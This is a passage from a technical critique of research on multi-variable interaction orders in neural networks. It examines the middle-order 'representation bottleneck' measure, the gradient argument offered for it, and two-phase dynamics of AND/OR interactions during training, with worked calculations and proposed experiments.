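The most serious doubt about the dip is that it may come from the averaging that defines I⁽ᵐ⁾. There is only one context of size zero and one of size n−2, so the two ends of the curve involve no averaging. In the middle, I⁽ᵐ⁾ averages over an enormous number of contexts, so the cancellation described in the previous section can have its largest effect there.

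A function with no structure at all shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every v(S) is an independent random number from a normal distribution with variance σ². For a given pair, each Δv combines four scores that appear in no other context, so it has variance 4σ² and is independent of the rest. The average of C(n−2, m) such terms has a standard deviation of

2σ / √C(n−2, m)

The table gives the result for n = 12, the number of columns in the census data. Both J(m) and the relative sizes are calculated here for an average over all contexts.

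| Context order m | Number of contexts | Size relative to the ends | J(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.32 |
| 1 and 9 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 2 and 8 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 3 and 7 | 120 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 4 and 6 | 210 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The measured strength of middle-order interactions falls to about 1/16 of that at the lowest and highest orders. This bottleneck appears even though the function involves no learning and its interactions in any single context are just as strong with half the variables visible as with none or all.

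For photographs, the calculation has to account for sampling. With 256 patches, averaging over every possible context would shrink the middle orders by a factor of about 4 × 10³⁷, but averaging over a sample of 100 contexts shrinks them by a factor of 10. The factor is also 10 at 0.05n, where there are still far more than 100 possible contexts. Independent noise would therefore produce a curve with a spike at each extreme and a flat line in between, at a tenth of the height. The 2021 paper describes a broader shape, with high values up to about 0.1n and again from about 0.9n. So the image classifiers do not behave like independent noise, which is unsurprising because two images that differ by one patch usually get similar scores.

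A smoother random function avoids this mismatch. Let v(S) be a sum of parities of two and three variables, each multiplied by an independent random coefficient of the same typical size. The parity of i and j contributes the same amount to their interaction at every order. Each parity of i, j and a third variable contributes an amount proportional to 1 − 2m/(n−2), the V-shaped case from the previous section. A pair belongs to one parity of the first kind and n−2 of the second, so the typical size of its interaction at order m is proportional to

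√[1 + (n−2)(1 − 2m/(n−2))²]

With 256 patches, this is about 90% of its end value at order 0.05n, 80% at 0.1n and 6% in the middle. Estimating it from 100 sampled contexts raises the middle value to about 12%. The curve is high near both ends and low in the middle, as in the published description, even though the coefficients are random. Adding parities of more variables would not raise the middle, because their averages shrink even faster towards it.

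We should therefore expect weak middle orders whenever the interaction between a pair of variables depends heavily on which other variables are visible. Deng and colleagues come close to this explanation in their 2025 paper when they describe the orders, writing that middle-order effects "fluctuate strongly with the specific contextual composition". If these fluctuations cancel out in real networks, the low values of J(m) do not show that the networks represent such interactions weakly.

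### Telling the explanations apart

The graph paper measured the image classifiers it tested before training and found that the dip was already present. This considerably weakens the argument from training curves that learning causes the dip, because a pattern visible at epoch 10 may have existed before training began.

The dip in a trained network is not necessarily just a leftover from its random starting point. An untrained classifier usually gives nearly the same probabilities for every image, so its interactions are likely to be very small, but J(m) doesn't show this because it rescales them to an average of 1. Training may add far larger interactions with a similar curve. Reporting A(m) alongside J(m) would show how much training adds at each order.

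Another test would take less compute because it needs no new networks. For each pair and order, it would average the absolute value of Δv over contexts, instead of averaging Δv first and then taking the absolute value. This can be calculated from the sampled scores that produce J(m). For the random functions above, the resulting curve would be flat, because single-context interactions are equally large at all orders. If the curve for trained networks dipped at middle orders, as J(m) does, then pairs really would interact more weakly when about half the image is visible. Neither paper by Deng and colleagues reports such a curve.

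Another test would be to train on randomly assigned labels. A large enough network can still memorise them, but they have no relation to the content of the images. A dip of the same depth would mean that the curve does not depend on the task, while a change in the curve would mean that J(m) depends at least partly on it.

The most informative experiment would train a network on data with a known interaction at the middle orders and check whether the network learns it. The data could be a table with 12 columns of zeros and ones, with zero as the masked value. The true log odds would be +2 when at least six columns contain a one and −2 otherwise, so the labels would be drawn at random with an 88% or 12% chance of being positive. For the input where all 12 columns contain a one, the threshold calculation in the previous section gives every pair an interaction of +4 at m = 4, −4 at m = 5, and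 zero at all other orders. The correct J(m) is therefore 5.5 at those two orders and zero elsewhere. There are only 4,096 possible inputs, so the experimenter could compare the network's curve with the correct one exactly, without sampling contexts. Matching the true probabilities on every input would fix all the interactions, so a network with weak middle orders would have measurable errors in its predictions.

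Nobody appears to have published J(m) curves for shuffled labels or for planted interactions of this kind. The nearest substitutes are the radar results, the graph results, and the networks that Deng and colleagues trained with an extra loss term to strengthen chosen orders. In all three cases the middle orders can be strong, so neither the definition of J(m) nor gradient descent forces them to be weak.

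## The argument from gradients, premise by premise

Deng and colleagues attribute the middle-order bottleneck to gradient descent. They argue that each context order contributes to every training step, and that the middle orders contribute least. They presented this argument as a proof in 2021 and restated it in 2025 with a more intuitive explanation. The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on assumptions about the gradients, and their own measurements contradict some of those assumptions.

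### Splitting an update by context order

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If v(N) is the log odds of that class, the loss equals log(1 + e^(−v(N))), and its slope with respect to v(N) is −(1−p). A training step on one example is therefore

ΔW = η(1−p) ∂v(N)/∂W

The output v(N) is the sum of v(∅), the effects of single variables and the weighted interactions w(m) I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j), so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. The part of the update that belongs to the pair i, j at context order m is

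ΔW⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = η(1−p) w(m) ∂I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j)/∂W

With 256 patches, there are 32,640 pairs and 255 orders, which makes 8.3 million combinations. The factor η(1−p) is the same for all of them, so any difference between orders must come from the weight w(m), which falls as m rises, or from the gradient of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j).

### The theorem

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) is an average over C(n−2, m) contexts, so its gradient is the average of the gradients of Δv(i,j,S) over those contexts. Deng and colleagues assume that the single-context gradients have mean zero and that each coordinate has the same variance σ² at every context size. Their 2021 proof also relies on the gradients from different contexts being independent, which they state as fact and do not list among the theorem's assumptions.

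The average of M independent numbers with mean zero and variance σ² has variance σ²/M. For a network with K parameters, the expected squared length of one part of the update is therefore

E‖ΔW⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j)‖² = K [η(1−p) w(m)]² σ² / C(n−2, m)

Taking the square root and dropping the factors that do not depend on m gives the *learning strength*:

F(m) ∝ (n−m−1)/(n(n−1)) × 1/√C(n−2, m)

The table shows the two factors for n = 12, as in the census data, each relative to its value at m = 0.

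| Context order m | Number of contexts | Weight w(m) | 1/√(number of contexts) | F(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.55 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.45 | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.091 |

The fourth column is the same curve as for a random function in the previous section, because the calculation is the same with gradients in place of scores. F(m) is that curve multiplied by a declining weight. It dips in the middle, but it is much lower at the highest order than at the lowest. The highest order has a learning strength of 0.091, below that of order 2.

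### Large variance or small gradient?

The 2025 paper calls the number of contexts, C(n−2, m), the *contextual variability* of an order. According to its abstract, high variability at middle orders yields "large gradient variance" and makes those interactions hard to learn. The theorem seems to imply the opposite, since the variance of the averaged gradient is σ²/C(n−2, m), which is smallest for middle orders.

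The two statements concern different gradients. At middle orders there are many contexts, and their gradients often point in different directions, so they largely cancel and their average is small. This small average is the weak learning signal. "Large variance" can only describe the differences between gradients from different contexts, because the theorem assumes that the variance of single-context gradients is σ² at every order.

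The paper's corollary, that learning strength falls as contextual variability rises, also needs a correction because it omits the weight. Orders 0 and 10 in the table both have a single context, but their learning strengths differ by a factor of 11. From order 5 to order 6, the number of contexts and F(m) both fall.

### Fitting the curve with fewer variables

For 256 patches, the formula gives absurdly small values. The learning strength relative to order 0 is about 10⁻³⁸ at middle orders. It has already fallen to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at m = 13 (0.05n), where the measured interactions are still strong.

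Deng and colleagues therefore replace n with a smaller number, n′, when they compare F(m) with the measured J(m). They reason that a network's internal features are redundant, so the effective number of dimensions is much lower than the number of patches. They scale both curves to 1 at order 0 and find close agreement. In their conference slides, they call the two distributions "well matched".

The choice of n′ sets both the depth of the dip and the height of the right-hand end, which is always 1/(n′−1).

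| n′ | Lowest value of F(m) | Value at the highest order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 0.031 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.0023 | 0.053 |
| 256 | 10⁻³⁸ | 0.004 |

This makes the fit a test of the curve's shape, because the formula can't produce some shapes for any n′, such as a curve whose two ends are equally high. With n′ = 6 the curve does not rise again at all, and a larger n′ gives a clearer rise only by lowering both the middle and the right-hand end. A good match therefore shows that the measured curve belongs to this narrow family.

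It does not show that the proposed mechanism produced the curve. The proof counts contexts made of patches, and I⁽ᵐ⁾ averages over C(254, m) of them no matter how redundant the network's features are. Justifying n′ would require either defining interactions between internal features and repeating the proof for those, or measuring n′ independently. Sampling may also partly explain why n′ has to be small, since averaging 100 contexts shrinks independent values only about as much as the full average would with n′ = 11.

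A stricter test would use the census table with n = 12, leaving nothing to adjust. The 2021 paper shows the fit only for networks trained on ImageNet.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) criticise the formula on the same point in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, the graph-network study that found the dip before training. They note that with 100 or more variables, F(m) is practically zero except at the lowest orders, so networks should be unable to learn middle or high orders at all. Yet networks predict well how proteins bind to each other, which Wu and colleagues say requires such interactions. Nobody has shown that protein binding needs high *context* orders in particular, so this example is weaker than it looks. The mathematical objection still holds, however, and n′ is the only answer to it.

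### Do the gradients average to zero?

Deng and colleagues checked the zero-mean assumption on a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. They used 10 images, 10 pairs of patches in each image and 1,000 contexts to compute gradients of Δv with respect to the parameters of the first convolutional layer. They then projected these gradients onto the five principal directions, along which the gradients vary most. They did this at three context sizes, before training and after 40 epochs.

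None of the means exceeded about 10% of the corresponding standard deviation, and with half the patches visible none exceeded 2%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the assumption holds.

The theorem, however, needs more than a small mean, because averaging removes random variation but leaves a constant mean unchanged. If the mean is 1% of the standard deviation, the averaged gradient cannot fall below 1% of the single-context value, which is 36 orders of magnitude larger than the predicted 10⁻³⁸.

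The check also pools different pairs and images, which can hide correlation between a pair's gradients in different contexts. Suppose the gradient is +1 in every context for half the pairs and −1 in every context for the other half. The pooled mean is zero, as the theorem requires, but averaging over contexts doesn't shrink any pair's gradient, because it is the same in every context. The argument therefore depends on independence across contexts, which the zero-mean check cannot test.

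### Are the contexts independent?

Independence is implausible because two random contexts of 127 patches drawn from the same 254 share about half their patches. The network, the image and the pair are also the same in both.

Even weak dependence changes the result completely. If the gradients from any two contexts have a correlation of ρ, the average over M contexts has variance

σ² [ρ + (1−ρ)/M]

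As M grows, the second term vanishes and the first remains. With ρ = 0.1, the average approaches √0.1 (about 0.32) times the single-context value. To two decimal places, this ratio is the same with 252 contexts as with 10⁷⁵.

This removes the dip entirely. With 256 patches and ρ = 0.1 at every order, F(m) is 0.16 in the middle, but the weight reduces it to 0.004 at the highest order. The learning strength of the highest order is then 40 times smaller than that of the middle, and the predicted curve slopes down. The theorem predicts a recovery at high orders only because the number of contexts changes so sharply that it overrides the weight.

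Deng and colleagues do not report correlations between contexts, but their tables give a rough idea of them. At each context size they pooled 100,000 gradients. If these were independent with a true mean of zero, the pooled mean would typically be about 0.3% of the standard deviation. The reported means are typically about 1% of the standard deviation when half the patches are visible, and about 5% when 5% or 95% of the patches are visible.

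We would expect means of that size from about 10,000 independent gradients in the middle and about 350 near the ends. Dividing by the 100 combinations of image and pair gives about 100 effectively independent contexts in the middle and three or four near the ends, out of the 1,000 sampled. The averaged gradient would then be about a tenth of the single-context value in the middle and about half near the ends. These estimates rest on five directions in one layer and treat different pairs and images as independent, so they could easily be off by a factor of two or more. They still rule out anything like 10⁻³⁸, and they support the idea that gradients cancel most in the middle.

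The same data would allow a direct test. For each pair, one would average the 1,000 gradients and compare the length of the average with the typical length of a single gradient. If the contexts were independent, the ratio would be about 3%.

### Is the variance the same at every order?

The supplement to the 2021 paper also shows that the variance is not constant. After 40 epochs, the standard deviation along the first principal direction was 0.40 with 5% of the patches visible, 0.87 with half visible and 1.55 with 95% visible. Across the five directions, the standard deviation was about three to four times larger with 95% visible than with 5% visible. Before training, the ratio was only about two.

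Deng and colleagues call this difference negligible because √C(n−2, m) varies much more. That is true for independent contexts and n = 256, but not for the small n′ they need for the fit. With n′ = 12, the formula gives 0.091 for the highest order, and a threefold larger standard deviation would raise that to about 0.27. A factor of three also matters as much as anything else in the formula once contexts are correlated.

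In a related objection, Wu and colleagues say that the theorem wrongly assumes the gradients follow a normal distribution, when their spread depends on the context size, the data and the architecture. They are mistaken about the normal distribution, since the theorem uses only means, variances and independence, and would hold for any distribution. Their point about the spread agrees with the supplement, where the spread depends on context size and changes during training.

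After training, single-context gradients were about twice as large with half the patches visible as with 5% visible. A pair's interaction in one half-visible image is therefore more responsive to parameter changes than its interaction in a nearly empty image. This is a bigger problem for the claim that middle-order interactions are hard to learn, since their weakness arises when the contexts are averaged.

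### Parts of an update are not separate lessons

The theorem measures each part of the update as if the network learned that part in isolation. But all the parts act on the same parameters, so this measurement can be badly misleading, as a simple case shows.

Suppose the two patches in the lone-pair example from the section on the meanings of order add a parameter, a, to the score instead of 1. The gradient of Δv(i,j,S) with respect to a is then 1 in every context, so a step that raises a by 0.1 also raises I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) by 0.1 at every order. The network learns all 255 orders equally and simultaneously. Splitting the update by order still assigns 255 times as much of it to the lowest order as to the highest, because the parts differ only in the weight w(m).

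In a real network, the change in one interaction is the sum of the effects of all 8.3 million parts, plus the part for single variables. The interaction's own part is only one of these, so a middle-order interaction could change mostly because of updates assigned to other orders.

Treating the parts as real components of training raises a further difficulty. Ordinary training uses only complete images, so the update depends only on the gradient of v(N), but the parts also contain gradients of scores on masked images. With two variables, the effect of i alone contributes +v(i), and the interaction between i and j contributes −v(i). These gradients cancel when the parts are added together, as do those of every other masked score. Much of what F(m) measures is therefore absent from the optimizer's step.

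The conclusion depends on how we split v(N). For example, the AND interactions also add up to v(N), each with a weight of 1. Suppose the gradients of the masked scores v(S) are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, which is enough to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The AND interaction of s variables is a sum of 2^s such scores with plus and minus signs, so its gradient has a typical size proportional to 2^(s/2). For 12 variables, the interaction among all 12 would have a learning strength 45 times that of a single variable. With this split, the same update and assumptions imply that networks learn interactions among the largest sets of variables best.

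### Is a larger update more learning?

F(m) is a length, so it doesn't measure direction. Learning depends on many updates pushing the same way. Over 10,000 steps, pushes of 0.01 in a constant direction add up to 100, while pushes of 0.1 in random directions typically add up to only 10 because most of them cancel. So an order with a small F(m) could still gain steadily throughout training.

The assumption of zero mean makes this worse because it removes any direction that pairs and contexts share. Only variation remains, and the theorem counts it as learning. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023), from the same research group, treats variation in AND interactions as an obstacle. It takes how strongly a network encodes an interaction to be roughly proportional to the interaction's mean *divided* by its variance when the input is perturbed.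 That variance comes from input noise rather than changes in context, so the two papers do not formally contradict each other. But they show that a large variance is not in itself evidence of strong learning.

F(m) also does not depend on the task. The labels enter only through the factor 1−p, which is the same at every order. If F(m) determined what networks learn, all networks with the same number of inputs would have the same curve, whether they classified photographs or predicted molecular properties.

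Wu and colleagues trained EGNN, a graph network that links each atom to its nearest neighbours, on QM8, a dataset of small molecules. Before training, J(m) was concentrated at orders below 0.3n. After training, it was high mainly between 0.5n and 0.8n. Training therefore moved interaction strength into the middle orders, even though the learning signal is weakest there according to the theorem. The dip in their image classifiers was present before training, so updates can't have caused it.

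### What the theorem establishes

Deng and colleagues could answer many of these objections by giving up the exact formula and keeping its central idea. Instead of independent contexts, they would need only contexts that disagree more at middle orders, and there is good reason to expect this. Two random contexts of 13 patches differ in about 25 patches on average, as do two contexts of 241, because most of their patches are the same. Two contexts of 127 differ in 127 on average. If gradients become less similar as the contexts differ more, they will cancel most at middle orders.

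They also don't need to treat the parts of an update as separate. For any small change in the parameters, whatever its cause, I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) changes by at most the length of its gradient times the length of the parameter change. An interaction with a short gradient therefore changes slowly under any update. This argument doesn't involve the weight w(m), so it can account for high values at both ends of the curve. The rough estimates above suggest that the effect is real. Combining the cancellation with the growth in single-context gradients makes the averaged gradient in the middle around 0.4 times as long as at 0.05n and about an eighth as long as at 0.95n.

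This version of the argument is plausible, and one could test it by measuring those lengths directly. But it explains only why the *average* interaction at a middle order changes slowly. The average changes slowly because the interactions in individual contexts change in different directions. Each may still change quickly, as it would in a network learning the parity of three variables. The molecule results also show that a limit on the speed of each step does not determine where the network will be after thousands of steps.

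The theorem thus proves that if the gradients in different contexts are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the typical size of their average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of contexts. Correlation between contexts weakens this shrinkage but may leave a dip in J(m). The theorem does not show that a network trained by gradient descent has trouble learning how two inputs interact when half of the others are visible.

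## What training adds and removes, counted by sets of inputs

A second account of how networks learn interactions, from the research group that made the gradient argument, uses set order (the size of the interacting set) instead of context order (the number of other variables visible). In this account, the middle orders dominate before training, fade in its early stage, and grow again once the network begins to overfit, or fit details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

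### The two phases

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) first described this pattern in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN*. They trained image classifiers (LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-16) on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CUB-200-2011 (bird photographs). They also trained two small BERT models on film-review sentiment and DGCNN on 3D shapes. Training lasted 512 epochs.

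Computing every interaction among n variables requires 2^n masked outputs, so they studied only ten variables per example. For most images, they divided an early feature map into 8 by 8 patches and drew ten at random from the central 6 by 6. For sentences, they drew ten tokens (words or parts of words), and for shapes, they drew ten of 30 clusters of points. Each example needs 1,024 masked outputs, which yield 1,023 AND and 1,023 OR interactions.

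At each set order, they added up the sizes of the *salient* interactions, those larger than a chosen threshold. In a follow-up the same year, Ren and colleagues set the threshold at 3% of the average size of v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the score on the intact input and the score on the fully masked input. Later papers from the group use 2%.

Before training, most of the total strength was at middle set orders, with little at either end. In the first phase, middle- and high-order interactions shrank towards zero and low-order ones grew. In the second, the network gradually added interactions of increasing order. The follow-up found the same sequence in AlexNet, VGG, BERT and DGCNN.

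Zhang and colleagues say that the second phase coincides with overfitting, because it starts when the gap between test loss and training loss begins to widen. This is partly true by definition, since they used the widening gap to mark the start of the phase. But in most of the networks, almost all the interactions that remained just before the gap widened were of the lowest orders, and that finding does not depend on the definition. Test accuracy also kept rising in the second phase, so the network was still learning something useful while the higher orders returned.

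An interaction can also seem to be removed when its strength hasn't changed. Ren and colleagues divide the strength at each order by the average over all orders, so an order can shrink on their plots because others have grown. The threshold for counting an interaction as salient also moves during training. Suppose the typical difference between intact and masked scores grows from 0.1 to 5. A 3% threshold then rises from 0.003 to 0.15, so an interaction that stays at 0.02 is counted as salient at the start but not later. Plots of unnormalised strength with a fixed threshold would separate real removal from these effects.

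More direct evidence links high-order interactions to memorisation. Zhang and colleagues gave wrong labels to 0.17% of the training examples and compared 100 of these with 100 correctly labelled ones. The networks used interactions of much higher order on the mislabelled examples, which they could fit only by memorising them.

High-order interactions also return on only some of the training data. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* that complex interactions with opposing effects emerged on a minority of examples, while the network continued to classify the rest with simple ones. The affected examples overlapped with the highest-loss examples but were not identical to them. Which examples were affected depended mainly on the random parameters in the network's early layers, so two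 networks with the same architecture and training data could have completely different sets. A high-order interaction that appears late in training is therefore often specific to that training run rather than a property of the image.

### Why larger sets come late

The group's explanation is that interactions among many variables are unstable. In 2023, Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, calculated how much an AND interaction varies when random noise perturbs the input. For the simplest term in its expansion, scaled to an average of 1, the variance is

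(1 + (σ/τ)²)^s − 1

where s is the set order, σ is the size of the noise and τ is the distance between a variable's value and its baseline. If σ is half of τ, the variance is 0.25 for one variable, 2.1 for five and 8.3 for ten. The growth is exponential only when the noise is fairly large. If σ is a tenth of τ, the variance rises almost in proportion to the order, from 0.01 for one variable to 0.10 for ten.

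Liu and colleagues then added small perturbations to real inputs and found that the measured variance did grow roughly exponentially with order. The networks they tested included AlexNet, VGG-11 and two ResNets on photographs, and five-layer networks on the census and television tables that Deng and colleagues had used to study context order. The alternating sum that defines an AND interaction probably contributes to the growth, since each additional variable doubles the number of outputs in the sum.

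For each interaction, they also divided the size of its average effect across examples of the same class by the standard deviation of that effect. Low-order interactions had higher ratios at every stage of training, so they pushed the score in a more consistent direction, and they approached their final values earlier. This makes sense for a network that learns from many examples at once, because conflicting updates from different examples cancel.

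Ren and colleagues turn the idea into a mathematical model of training. They write the score on a masked input as a weighted sum of triggers. The trigger t_T(S) is 1 if every variable in T is visible and 0 otherwise, and its weight w_T is the AND interaction of T. They treat learning as a regression that adjusts these weights to make the sum fit y(S), the fully trained network's scores on the masked versions of one example.

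Without anything further, the best weights are simply the final ones, w*, and the model has no intermediate stages. To create them, Ren and colleagues assume that a network's parameters begin as pure noise and become less noisy as training proceeds. Since output noise of variance σ² becomes noise of variance 2^k σ² in an AND interaction of k variables, they add noise ε_T with variance 2^|T| σ² to each trigger and look for the weights that minimise

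L(w) = average of [y(S) − Σ_T w_T (t_T(S) + ε_T)]²

where the average is over all masked inputs and over the noise. The noise terms are independent with mean zero, so expanding the square gives

L(w) = average over S of [y(S) − Σ_T w_T t_T(S)]² + σ² Σ_T 2^|T| w_T²

This is ridge regression, a standard method that fits data while penalising large weights. Here the penalty doubles with every variable added to a set. The solution is

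ŵ = (AᵀA + 2ⁿC)⁻¹ AᵀA w*

A is a table of zeros and ones that shows which triggers are on, with a row for each masked input and a column for each set. C is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances.

The effect is easiest to see if the network has only one interaction, among k variables. Its trigger is on in one of every 2^k masked inputs, so the loss is (w* − w)²/2^k + 2^k σ² w². Minimising this gives

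w = w* / (1 + 4^k σ²)

When the noise variance σ² is 0.1, the effect of one variable has reached 71% of its final value, the effect of a pair 38%, and the effect of a set of five 1%. When σ² is 0.001, the effects of one variable and of a pair are both above 98%, and the effect of a set of five is at 49%. For each variable added to a set, the noise variance has to fall by a factor of four before the network learns half of the interaction.

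Ren and colleagues state that when there are many interactions at once, low orders keep a relative advantage that shrinks as the noise falls, and they check this numerically for several values of n. In their account, the network moves from random initial interactions to the solution for a large σ² in the first phase, and σ² gradually declines in the second.

This derivation depends on two steps more than the paper suggests, and one concerns the size of the noise. The lemma's noise for an interaction does not depend on the interaction's strength. Moving that noise onto the trigger means dividing it by w_T, so its variance should be 2^|T| σ²/w_T², but Ren and colleagues drop the division as a simplification. If we keep it, the penalty becomes σ² Σ_T 2^|T|, which does not depend on the weights. The best weights are then the final ones at every noise level, and nothing delays the high-order interactions.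 The theory therefore works only if the noise in an interaction grows in proportion to its strength. That is plausible if small changes in the parameters disturb strong interactions more than weak ones, but the lemma does not establish it.

The other concerns masking. The factor of four combines a factor of two from the noise with another factor of two from masking. The second arises because the regression treats all masked inputs equally, and a larger set is completely visible in fewer of them. Ordinary training, however, uses intact inputs, on which every AND trigger is on.

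To compare the theory with experiment, Ren and colleagues took w* from the trained network's salient interactions and chose the σ² that best matched the measured distribution at each epoch. The theoretical curves follow the measured ones closely, which supports the claim that networks move through a particular family of distributions, from mostly low orders to the final mixture. The comparison cannot test the timing of this change, because the timing comes from the fitted σ². The theory also cannot predict which interactions a network will finally learn, since it takes them as given. Measuring the parameter noise independently would allow a much stronger test, just as measuring n′ independently would for the gradient argument.

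### Do the high-order interactions generalise?

Several of the group's papers compare the average interactions in training examples with those in test examples of the same class. The similarity falls as set order rises. Part of this fall could come from measurement noise, which also increases with order.

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) proposes a more specific rule. Interactions that generalise follow a decay-shaped distribution, with most of their strength at low orders, while those that do not generalise follow a spindle-shaped one, with most of their strength at middle orders. In the paper's experiments, the networks had a decay-shaped distribution at the end of the first phase, and the changes during overfitting were spindle-shaped.

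The paper also adds random noise to the parameters of trained networks and, in a separate test, adds adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image calculated to alter the output. Both produced spindle-shaped changes that grew with the size of the disturbance. This shows what damage to a network looks like in these plots, but it is weaker evidence about learned patterns, which need not resemble random damage.

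To separate the two kinds in a real network, the paper fits the sum of two curves to the strengths at each order. One curve, the spindle, is proportional to the binomial coefficient C(αn, m), where m is the set order and the adjustable α allows for a smaller effective number of variables. The other, the decay curve, comes from the noise theory. According to the paper, the fit describes a general trend and cannot be used to tell whether any particular interaction generalises.

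A simple rule can produce a spindle too. Suppose the log odds rise by 1 when at least five of ten patches are visible. The formula given earlier for majority-like functions then gives a total AND strength of 252 at order 5, 1,050 at order 6, 1,800 at order 7, 1,575 at order 8, 700 at order 9 and 126 at order 10. The positive and negative effects almost exactly cancel, which the group also treats as a sign of overfitting. Yet the rule only counts patches and could work just as well on new images. A network that develops a sharper threshold late in training would therefore seem to be acquiring complex interactions that do not generalise. The signs of the effects may help to distinguish the two cases, since all the effects at a given order have the same sign in this example, whereas the reported spindles have positive and negative effects at every order.

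He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a more direct test. They trained a second, baseline network on the test data and counted an interaction as generalisable if it was salient in both networks with the same sign. They described three phases instead of two. The network first removes noise, then learns interactions of increasing order that generalise less and less well, while the test loss continues to fall, but more slowly. The third phase is the only one in which most new interactions are useless on new data. This account fits the rising test accuracy better than a single overfitting phase does.

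In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (August 2026), Zhang, Ren and Lou split the Tiny-ImageNet training set in half and trained a VGG-16 on each half. Over 70% of the total first-order effect in one network also appeared in the other, compared with 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. Across orders, the share was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones. After eight epochs, most of the effects' strength was at orders 1 and 2.

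Unrelated networks would agree by chance much less often at order 6 than at order 1. If the effects of all ten single variables are salient in both networks, unrelated networks would agree on the sign half the time. At order 6 there are 210 possible sets. If about 4% of their interactions are salient in each network, only about 2% of one network's salient interactions would match those of an unrelated network. The observed agreement of a third is far above that. Many of the sixth-order interactions are therefore shared patterns, although a smaller proportion is shared than at order 1.

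Sharing is limited evidence. Both halves come from one dataset, so the two networks can learn the same misleading correlation, and they may respond to masked patches in the same unnatural way. Zhang and colleagues also follow earlier work on extracting interactions shared by models. If their method favours fits that the networks agree on, it will raise the percentages at all orders.

### One random function, two opposite curves

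In the first account, networks represent middle-order interactions weakly. In the second, an untrained network has most of its strength in those interactions. A calculation for random outputs shows that both can be true of the same function.

If every v(S) is an independent random number with variance σ² and there are n = 10 variables, an AND interaction of k variables has a typical size of 2^(k/2) σ. There are C(10,k) sets of k variables, so the total absolute strength at set order k is proportional to C(10,k) × 2^(k/2). J(m) is proportional to 1/√C(8,m), by the earlier calculation for random functions.

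| Order | Sets of this size | Typical AND effect, in units of σ | Share of total AND strength | J(m) at this context order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 2.59 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.2% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 45 | 2.0 | 1.3% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.8 | 5.0% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 210 | 4.0 | 12.5% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 252 | 5.7 | 21.2% | 0.35 |
| 6 | 210 | 8.0 | 25.0% | 0.49 |
| 7 | 120 | 11.3 | 20.2% | 0.92 |
| 8 | 45 | 16.0 | 10.7% | 2.59 |
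| 9 | 10 | 22.6 | 3.4% | – |
| 10 | 1 | 32.0 | 0.5% | – |

Total AND strength peaks at order 6, while J(m) is lowest at order 4. Both results come from the large number of combinations at middle orders. Total AND strength *sums* absolute values over sets, so it grows with the number of sets, whereas J(m) *averages* signed values over contexts, which cancel when there are many of them. The average size of a single AND effect, by contrast, rises with order.

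A 3% threshold barely affects this result, because even among first-order effects about 98% would exceed it. Fitting OR interactions as well could shift the peak. Zhang, Lin and colleagues derive their spindle from a slightly different assumption, that all interactions have the same variance. The total is then proportional to C(n,k) and peaks at order 5. This assumption conflicts with the noise theory published later the same year, in which the variance doubles with each added variable. Both assumptions give a spindle because in both cases the total depends on the number of sets at each order.

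Untrained networks are smoother than independent noise, so the calculation may not match them in detail. But it accounts for the general shape of both the spindle before training and the dip in J(m) that Wu and colleagues found at epoch 0. Neither pattern requires the network to treat any order differently from the others.

The two accounts are also compatible after training. Suppose a network with ten input variables has only AND interactions among pairs and triples, with independent random effects of the same typical size. By the formula connecting sets to contexts, the typical interaction of a pair at context order m is proportional to √(1 + m²/8). It is three times as strong at the highest order (m = 8) as at the lowest (m = 0), although no set has more than three members. A network can therefore lose its high-order sets in the first phase and still have strong interactions at high context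 orders. This may happen on the census and television tables, where Deng and colleagues found relatively strong interactions at high context orders and Liu and colleagues found that large sets are slow to learn.

### How much comes from the method

The set-based account depends on the claim that a few AND and OR interactions describe a network well. Zhang, Ren and Lou tested this on image classifiers, PointNet and ten language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The language models included Phi-4, five sizes of Qwen2.5, and versions of Qwen and Llama models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The score was the log odds of the word or part of a word the model predicted next, and the variables were ten words or phrases in the prompt.

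The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, out of about 2,000 for the language models. It did not change much with model size. The 100 strongest interactions reproduced the scores on all masked inputs with an R² of about 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. Fitting the same scores with only a constant, ten single effects and 45 pair effects (56 coefficients) would show how much the larger sets contribute.

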